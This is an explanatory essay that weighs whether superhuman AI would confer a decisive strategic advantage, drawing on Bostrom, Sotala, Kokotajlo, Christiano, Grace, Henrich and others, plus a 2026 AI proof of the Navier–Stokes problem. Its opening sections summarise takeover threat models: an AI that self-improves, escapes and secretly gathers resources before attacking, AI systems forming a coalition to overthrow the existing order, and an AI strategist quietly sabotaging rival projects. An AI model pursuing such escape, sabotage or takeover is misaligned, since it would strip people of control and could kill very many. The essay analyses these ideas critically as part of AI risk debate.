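# Whether superhuman intelligence would confer a decisive strategic advantage

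## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and where did the idea come from?

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority in technology and other resources great enough to let its holder take control of the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it common in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. Many people who fear AI, and many who want their own country to build it first, assume that a machine far more intelligent than any human would create such an advantage. The holder might be the machine itself, many machines acting together, or the government or company that controls them. Critics doubt that greater intelligence alone would be enough to overpower everyone else, though they seldom deny that such machines would be useful or even dangerous.

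### Bostrom's terms and their variants

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all areas of thought. This leaves open what such a system could do to the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction through AI, uses the word more broadly in *The Problem* (2024), for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Under that definition a superintelligence is militarily superior by definition, which settles part of the dispute in advance. Bostrom's narrower definition is more useful for asking whether intelligence brings power.

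Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A holder could have this advantage and still not dominate the world, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). Whether a technology provides such an advantage also depends on the era. One that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

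Such an advantage might produce a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone had adopted and that its followers enforced on one another. People under a singleton could pursue many different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. States might form a singleton by agreement, without any of them having an advantage over the others, and a country with a decisive advantage might choose not to form one, as the United States arguably chose not to in the few years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

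An AI system could do great harm without being able to dominate the world, which is what Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires. Suppose an AI launches an attack meant to destroy civilisation, and the attack succeeds but also destroys the power stations and data centres the AI runs on. Billions of people may be dead, but the AI never had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, because the attack left nobody in control of the world.

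Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, coined a term for a weaker advantage that covers such cases. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million deaths or more. An AI could reach that level without being superhuman in every field. Skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough, and the level of skill needed depends on how good the world's defences are. Even ordinary human intelligence can be enough, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

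Sotala also explains why an AI might try to take over long before it could expect to succeed. If two systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, then the longer one waits, the likelier it is that the other moves first. A system that puts its chances at 10 per cent today and 5 per cent next year would judge it best to act today. Such an attempt would probably fail, but it could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Refuting the claim about decisive advantage would therefore weaken predictions of lasting control by machines or a state, but it would not show that AI is safe.

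Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that takeover is the wrong event to watch and proposed looking instead for the point of no return, the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any machine holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, and rival projects are about to release their own versions. In another, fairly weak AI earns so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow AI development. In a third, AI persuasion tools leave public debate too tribal for any government to take the danger seriously, at a time when AI can do little else well and nobody has a decisive strategic advantage.

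A commenter objected that no such date exists independently of the means available, just as when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo accepted the point and answered that he had defined the date relative to a particular "we" with a particular amount of influence. The objection seems right, and it makes the point of no return a poor target for forecasts precise to the year. The idea is still useful as a warning to planners that their influence will probably run out before the takeover happens.

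*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's essay assessing specific routes to domination, changes the definition in two ways. First, it replaces world domination with the unilateral ability to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than one's own, while continuing one's own development. In Pimpale's view, an actor who can keep that up will eventually dominate, and the test is easier to apply. Second, it requires "plausible political will". A bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but it would not give a democracy one, because no democracy would use it.

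This makes sense, since a threat deters only if others believe it, but it combines two questions. A government's ability to disarm its rivals depends on technology and geography, while its willingness to do so depends on its leaders, who may change at the next election. Bostrom's version is better to reason with because it keeps these questions separate. Since 2026, analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, have also used the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing economic lead.

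### Who would hold the advantage

Talk of "AI taking over" leaves open who would own the AI. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that all the copies of an AI program together might far outperform the rest of humanity without the program having any strategic advantage, because the copies might work for different owners with different aims. In that case, the AI would not be what she called a "strategic unit". She added that new technologies usually end up spread across society in this way.

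To hold a decisive advantage, a single AI system would have to be able to defeat all of humanity and every other AI that people could use against it. Arguments that one system could do this therefore depend on a wide gap between the leading system and the next best. They are the oldest arguments in the field, and they include the scenario Sotala calls the classic takeover, in which one AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself, escapes, gathers resources in secret and attacks.

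Many AI systems acting together would not need that gap, because if every company's systems sided with one another, it would hardly matter which company was ahead. Anyone making this argument would instead have to show that the systems would combine, or at least that people everywhere would lose control at once. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described a gradual version, in which AI systems make up a growing share of the economy and so strengthen the incentive to hand over still more. Kokotajlo has in mind something closer to a revolution, in which powerful systems decide it is time to form a coalition and overthrow the existing order.

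When a state or a company holds the advantage, the AI has to obey it but needs no ambitions of its own. The state or company needs a lead over rivals who also have AI and may have nuclear weapons. Arguments for winning an AI race rest on this case, as do warnings that a small group could use AI to seize power in its own country. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, a prominent sceptic about sudden takeovers by a single project, finds it plausible that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he does not extend this to companies.

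Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. A company would not have to fight the United States government if it could capture that government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", and the company might already be controlled by AI systems it had built or bought. In a similar scenario from Sotala, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist, grows too powerful for society to stop, and becomes the dominant world power, while code written by the strategist quietly sabotages other AI projects. Google nominally holds the advantage, but an argument that starts with a company in charge can end with an AI in charge, and anyone making it then has to defend both cases.

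### Intelligence explosion, takeoff and the history of the idea

The idea predates the term "decisive strategic advantage." In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people could. The better machine could then improve on itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, which today would be described as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. His reasoning gives grounds to expect the loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the loop could run slowly or stop.

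*Takeoff* is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days or weeks and a slow one takes years, but usage varies. Kokotajlo, for example, uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly an Industrial Revolution that runs ten to a hundred times faster than the original. The speed matters because of its effect on rivals. According to Grace's summary of the historical races Bostrom examined, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its followers. If a project has a six-month lead and takeoff lasts two weeks, it will have a superintelligence long before the runner-up begins its own takeoff. In a five-year takeoff, the two projects would overlap for most of that time, and the outcome would depend on how long a lead has to be to be decisive and whether the leader could keep it.

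The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought Good's idea to a wide audience, mainly through a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. Vinge influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who was warning of the danger by 2001 and argued that a self-improving AI might pass from human level to far beyond it in days or hours. Pimpale also credits Yudkowsky with the term "pivotal act", meaning the use of an obedient AI to halt all competing AI projects. The ability to do this comes close to a decisive advantage held by a project's human operators. Meanwhile, Bostrom was writing about singletons. He thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, and he named a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology as a plausible route. In his 2014 book, he joined the two lines of thought by asking whether a single AI project might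 gain a large enough lead to dictate the future.

Christiano disputed the idea at once in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He observed that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition, because a small group with a better method still does less research than everybody else combined. He argued that anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage must therefore explain why AI is different. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and in the discussion that followed he noted that even this would yield only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies, or steal. Christiano thought AI was better suited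 to production than to war, and expected that governments would confiscate a rich firm's assets rather than let the firm plunder theirs. He did accept that a very rapid and unexpected jump in ability could bring a decisive advantage.

This outlook became more common from about 2018. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo reported hearing several times that growth would be continuous, that many projects would share in it through trade and theft, and that coalitions would form against any front-runner. He argued that a decisive advantage was still possible, but in 2021 he withdrew a central part of the argument after finding a mistake in how he had measured leads.

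Changes in the technology also made a decisive advantage seem less likely. Yudkowsky and others had at first expected AI to come from explicit programming, which a machine could revise quickly. Large language models instead need long, expensive training runs. Pimpale infers that a takeoff built on them would last months or years and involve several projects at once, and that a decisive advantage is therefore less likely. This inference holds as long as each advance requires another long training run.

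In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a new audience with *Situational Awareness*, a long essay widely read in government and the technology industry. He predicted that the United States and China would race to build AI with general human abilities, and he thought that a lead of only months could be decisive. He focused on nations, whereas Bostrom had written mainly about an AI or the project behind it. In its AI Action Plan, President Trump's administration later described AI development as a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

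### Present positions

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted the public statements of AI experts into doctrines of extinction, dominance and replacement. The four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. Their classification supports a closing argument for international limits, but it is still useful because it shows where the opposing camps agree.

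MIRI represents the extinction doctrine. Its researchers expect humanity to go extinct if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Advocates of national dominance, of whom Aschenbrenner is the clearest, expect AI that does AI research to widen the leader's margin without limit, until the leader can disarm its opponents easily and with little risk. They assume that the operators can control the AI. The two camps largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be, but disagree about whether it would obey. Evidence that intelligence does not easily produce power would therefore weaken both positions, while progress in controlling AI would only move people from one to the other.

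In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also think an all-out rush to build it would likely end in loss of control. In their view, rival states would attack or sabotage a project before it could give a nation such an advantage.

The replacement doctrine covers a looser group of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks, speed up science and perhaps destroy a great many jobs, in a world that still has separate states and a recognisable economy. People who describe AI as a "normal technology", a phrase popularised in 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, broadly belong here. Some of the statements that Amadori and colleagues collect for this camp are more about when advanced AI will arrive than how much power it would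 confer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would take years, if not decades. Even if he is right, AI that arrives late could still confer a decisive advantage. The relevant claim is the stronger one that no AI would let one actor prevail over all the others.

People do not always keep to one doctrine. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has expressed views that fit all three. He has written of turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and has published a hopeful essay in which AI cures most diseases and the existing order largely survives. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, has turned to the question of how to avoid the contest. He and many co-authors wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence.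 Under the plan, the United States and China would let each other see their AI research, so that neither has to race for fear that the other will build superintelligence first.

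## In what ways could a machine out-think people?

People who argue about what a superintelligence could do often have different machines in mind. Some imagine a single mind that thinks far faster than a human, others something like a company with a million employees, and others a mind with ideas no human could have. Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. All three fit his definition of superintelligence, but they suit different tasks.

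### Speed

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, meaning a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, a calendar year of thought takes 53 minutes, and a working year of 2,000 hours takes 12. At a million times human speed, a thousand years fit into one long working day. Bostrom imagines the 10,000-fold mind watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so it would be closer to one hour.)

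In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes on this part of Bostrom's book, Grace gives one reason to expect machines to think much faster than people: computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons. But that figure is a poor guide to the speed of thought, because a machine may need vastly more operations than a brain to take the same mental step.

The benefit of speed also depends on how much of a task consists of thinking. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The task then speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a project is 90 per cent thinking, a mind 10,000 times faster finishes it just under 10 times as fast, and a mind a million times faster does hardly any better. If the project is half thinking, faster thinking can at most halve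 the time.

The formula shows how two opposing views could both be right. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that human brain power is arguably the main factor limiting the pace of civilisation. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls this kind of belief "thinkism" in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He replies that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. In the project that is 90 per cent thinking, thought is the main bottleneck today, but once thinking speeds up, the remaining 10 per cent becomes the bottleneck.

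Long-distance communication would also seem slow to a very fast mind. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds that work closely together to share a building. Speed alone doesn't bring better ideas. Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

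### Numbers

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many general fields. Companies and academic disciplines are weaker versions. Bostrom thinks such collectives do best when they can split a problem into parts, work on the parts at the same time and check each answer separately. Engineers can design a spacecraft's engine and its radio in parallel, for example, but they can't divide up a long calculation in which every step needs the previous result.

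Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person thinking and acting at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. She infers that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do, at least as well, because it could do the parts of a divisible task one after another. Groups benefit from members who know different things, but she answers that a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Her comparison leaves out cost and feasibility. A developer who wants more thinking can usually buy more chips and run more copies, but making one copy think a thousand times faster may be impossible with current hardware.

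Coordination also takes computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares ways of organising AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. If *n* agents debate for *d* rounds and take *k* steps in each, they need roughly *d* × *n* × *k* calls to the model, while one agent working alone needs *k*. A hundred agents debating for five rounds would use about 500 times as much computation as one. Identical programs might avoid some of this computation by copying memories directly to one another, if they cooperate.

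Bostrom illustrates the effect of large numbers with an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, which has our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would live there at once, and he expects new ideas to appear very quickly. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* disputed this. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that advances per scientist had fallen at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. The overall rate of progress would then have stayed flat. He blamed organisation, arguing that scientists can't read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce.

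A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, offered a different explanation in the same discussion. The early experiments were simple, and each later one was harder because the easy results were gone. He also doubted that anyone would expect science to keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That is a good objection to the claim of flat progress, which may owe a lot to how people compile lists of great discoveries. But neither explanation suggests that a million times as many researchers would make a million times as many discoveries. The difference between the explanations matters for AI, because copies that share memories might avoid the problem of unread papers but would still run out of easy discoveries.

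### Quality

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Nobody has experience of intelligence above the human range, so he argues from cases below it. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, yet these animals lack complex language and make few long-term plans. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes, though the rest of their mind works normally. Such cases suggest that some abilities depend on special circuitry as well as general processing power. Humans may lack the circuitry for other abilities, and Bostrom thinks gaining one as useful as language would make us superintelligent.

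That makes quality superintelligence plausible, but direct evidence would be hard to get. The strongest form of the claim is that some thoughts are beyond any number of ordinary minds, which can't be true of problems whose answers people can check. If a theorem has a proof 1,000 symbols long in an alphabet of 50 symbols, a big enough crowd could find the proof by trying every possible string. But there are about 10<sup>1,699</sup> such strings and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, so no real crowd could do it. A sensible version of the claim is therefore about crowds of a practical size. Good evidence for it would be a problem on which adding more of the weaker minds stops helping, but which a better mind solves with less total computation.

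Bostrom expects quality to matter most for problems with many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately. He suggests that some scientific breakthroughs and kinds of strategy are like this. If he is right about strategy, a modest lead in quality might be worth more in a conflict than a large lead in numbers.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest can break down in this way when a smooth outside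 force acts on it.

On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier questions. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it had some groups try to prove that flows always stay smooth and others try to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They passed on the most useful ideas from each group and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

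This was mainly a feat of collective intelligence. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, that is about 40 tokens a second each, perhaps a dozen times the speed of human speech but far below Bostrom's factor of 10,000. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour, so they spent most of their time working separately. Mathematics suits this approach because many agents can try different ideas at once and a wrong idea wastes only computing time. Still, an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

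The evidence for superhuman quality is weaker. Quanta Magazine traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade that breaks down. The total outside force in their cascade was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. The agents found a cascade with a smooth force. That step was hard, but it completed a human plan. Few other mathematicians had pursued that plan, so the problem's long history doesn't show that a large group of people would have failed with it.

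On the other hand, OpenAI used a model significantly more capable than its best released model, and launched the effort partly because the new model had suddenly improved. Running 10,000 copies of the older model on the problem for the same time would help show how much the better model mattered, but OpenAI reports no such test. Credit for the proof is also in dispute. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to outside forces after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

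### Could each form produce the others?

Bostrom claims that a superintelligence of any of these forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. In his terms, the forms have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", meaning what each can do as it is. Ordinary minds, if fast or numerous enough, might design a mind whose thoughts were beyond them, because a designer doesn't need to be able to think those thoughts. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and OpenAI's staff trained a model that proved a theorem they had not proved themselves. Creating the other two forms looks easier for a quality superintelligence, since it could run more copies of itself or help design faster chips.

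The claim is therefore reasonable if much better minds are possible, but it sets no time limit. Bostrom accepts that, by the same reasoning, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build a superintelligence. He also claims that any of the three forms could create the others sooner than people could create any of them. This second claim is the one that matters in a contest with rivals, and Amdahl's law applies to it too. If building a better mind requires a new chip factory or a long training run, a fast thinker will still have to wait for that.

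### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a ladder with animals near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but people are better at many other things. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones at their own tasks. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a book on AI ethics, also treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and warns that extra mental capacity can be a burden if it uses more energy, or brings in more information than its owner can sift.

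One mind can be ahead of another on all the dimensions that matter for some purpose, even though Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence. A chess player who is better than another at openings, middlegames and endgames is stronger however the three skills are weighted. Bostrom's definition works in this way, since it requires superiority in nearly all areas of thought. Kelly also compares minds to machines, which as a class exceed people's physical abilities although no single machine beats an average person at everything. This comparison does little to ease worries about power, because an army doesn't need one machine that can fly, sail and dig when it can buy aircraft, ships and excavators. Similarly, a government with many specialised AI systems could out-think its rivals without owning any single system that was better than people at everything.

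Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, as temperature and speed do, and asks why people could not already be at the maximum. There is surely some limit, but it would be a strange coincidence if it were just above human level. Human brains must fit inside a skull, their neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom thinks humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that role by getting there first. That is a guess about evolution, but it is more plausible than the idea that evolution had already reached the maximum.

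### Headroom

Even a mind far above the human level can only do as well as a task allows. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. Fork design has very little, since even a brilliant designer could not make a fork twice as useful as those we have. Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, have little because they are too hard for anyone.

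Grace expects more room to improve on human performance in tasks that are limited by thinking time or that people do with clumsy methods. Mental arithmetic, for example, was clumsy because people can keep only a few digits in their heads, and calculators soon far surpassed them. She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall, but considers the question open.

In a contest, success depends on being better than the opponent, so there is no fixed level of performance beyond which further improvement stops helping. War, politics and business are partly contests, so a decisive strategic advantage might be possible even if most everyday products were already close to perfect. However, the other side can improve too. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing equally superb AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as they do now.

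## Does human dominance over other animals show that intelligence brings control?

Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so people who expect it to win often argue from human dominance over other animals. Gorillas are stronger than people but less intelligent, and their survival now depends on what people do. Those who make this argument infer that machines more intelligent than people would likewise decide what happens to us.

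Turing reached this conclusion in 1951, when he told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) reconstructs the reasoning. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, so when humans build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do.

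In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument. He argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. In his view, AI systems will eventually be better than humans at the tasks needed to keep that control. If the systems don't obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

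In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to two lines: advanced AI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight". The argument also assumes that AI would be more powerful than humans, so it can't help show that intelligence brings power. His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), explicitly states the missing assumption that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world.

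Grace and two co-authors set out the steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), which also lists objections. In outline:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control of the future.
3. AI will be that species.

The first step is a claim about the causes of something that has already happened, so evidence can bear on it directly.

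### Other species

If intelligence generally brought dominance, it should do so among other animals too. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside but are quite often killed by them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it or wipes out the animals that threaten it. If there is no such pattern, the gorilla problem rests on a single case, that of humans.

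Even in this one case, human control over other animals is incomplete. People have cleared forests and driven many large animals to extinction, but mosquitoes still kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. Small, widespread animals that breed quickly are hard to control, even if they have little intelligence.

The LessWrong author suggests that intelligence brings dominance only past a threshold that humans alone have crossed. This would explain both the leopards and the gorillas. It would also make the analogy much less useful for forecasting, because being smarter than humans would bring dominance only if there were a second threshold above us. The author thinks there might be one, but sees no reason to be 90 per cent confident of it. To judge whether it exists, we have to ask what the first threshold was.

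### Alice, Bob and the Inuit

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take up most of Alice's day, whereas Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents and can easily look up information. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. He also benefits from banks, instant messaging and other means of coordinating with millions of strangers. Grace says that human intelligence alone yields "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". On this account, an AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else would be in Alice's position.

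The timing of human success supports her. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Brains changed little over the last few thousand years, while human power over the environment grew enormously. That growth came from what anthropologists call cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and tools over generations beyond what any one person could invent. The best-known case for its importance is Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which draws on the fates of explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably.

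The philosopher Neil Levy (2016) applies this research to AI in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, which retells two of the stories. In 1846, sea ice trapped two British ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Every man died, although their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition and the Netsilik Inuit regarded the island as rich in resources. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. An Inuit winter outfit had three layers of stockings, each of a different design, under two kinds of boots. Snow houses had to stay above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, without the walls melting. Levy thinks nobody could work all this out alone.

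Crew size complicates the comparison. Franklin's ships carried more than a hundred men and Amundsen's carried seven, and seven people are much easier to feed by hunting.

The second story doesn't have this problem. In 1861, Aboriginal Australians gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from the seeds of a plant called nardoo. The explorers then refused further help and made their own, grinding the seeds and mixing them with water as they had seen others do, but they left out the roasting that came first. The food filled their stomachs but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. Because the food seemed to work, they had no way of deducing the missing step.

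Henrich's other kind of evidence is the loss of technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians no longer made bone tools, fitted winter clothing or much of the fishing gear that mainlanders used. In a 2004 paper, Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

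−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and a larger group has more of those. A population needs about 1,700 learners to maintain its level of skill if α is eight times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. A group that shrinks below the threshold gradually loses skill, even though its members are as intelligent as before.

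Some archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case, because people may also abandon a tool that is no longer worth the effort of making. The model is still useful for thinking about AI because it separates the number of minds from how accurately they learn from one another.

### Children and apes

Experiments can compare species more directly. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes the set as 16 tasks on two scales, one for the physical world, including quantities, hidden objects and tools, and one for social skills such as following a gaze or learning a solution from someone else. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, children scored about 74 per cent and the apes about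 half that. According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2007), one of Herrmann's co-authors, the idea behind this work is that human thought differs because people can learn from and collaborate with others, not because they have "more individual brainpower".

The equal scores on the physical tasks don't show that adult humans reason about objects no better than adult chimpanzees. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The test compared these children with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, and it shows that the children's social skills were already far ahead.

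The tests may also miss differences that matter. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. Either these animals are about equally good at such reasoning, or the tasks are too coarse to tell them apart.

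Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), tested whether groups could build on their own discoveries. They gave a puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, each depending on the one before and releasing a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared rewards, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did little of this. Children who received more of this help got further.

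These results fit Henrich's account well, but *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* later gave the box to children on their own, a control the original study lacked. Some of them reached the final stage without help. Since a child can solve the box alone, the chimpanzees' failure may be partly due to weaker individual problem-solving as well as a lack of teaching. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, also doubted that cumulative culture is totally absent in chimpanzees. She noted that they can imitate and that there are hints of teaching when they crack nuts.

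### How much credit does individual reasoning deserve?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual intelligence a larger role than Henrich does. He argues that other animals have minds built for particular recurring problems, while people can reason about anything and so cope with environments their ancestors never met. Levy calls this the Martian model, after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by working everything out from science. Levy replies that real people stranded in harsh places usually die. He adds that children often imitate others in situations where chimpanzees think for themselves. When experimenters raked in sweets with the tines pointing down, so that many slipped through, chimpanzees turned the rake over, but children copied the inefficient method.

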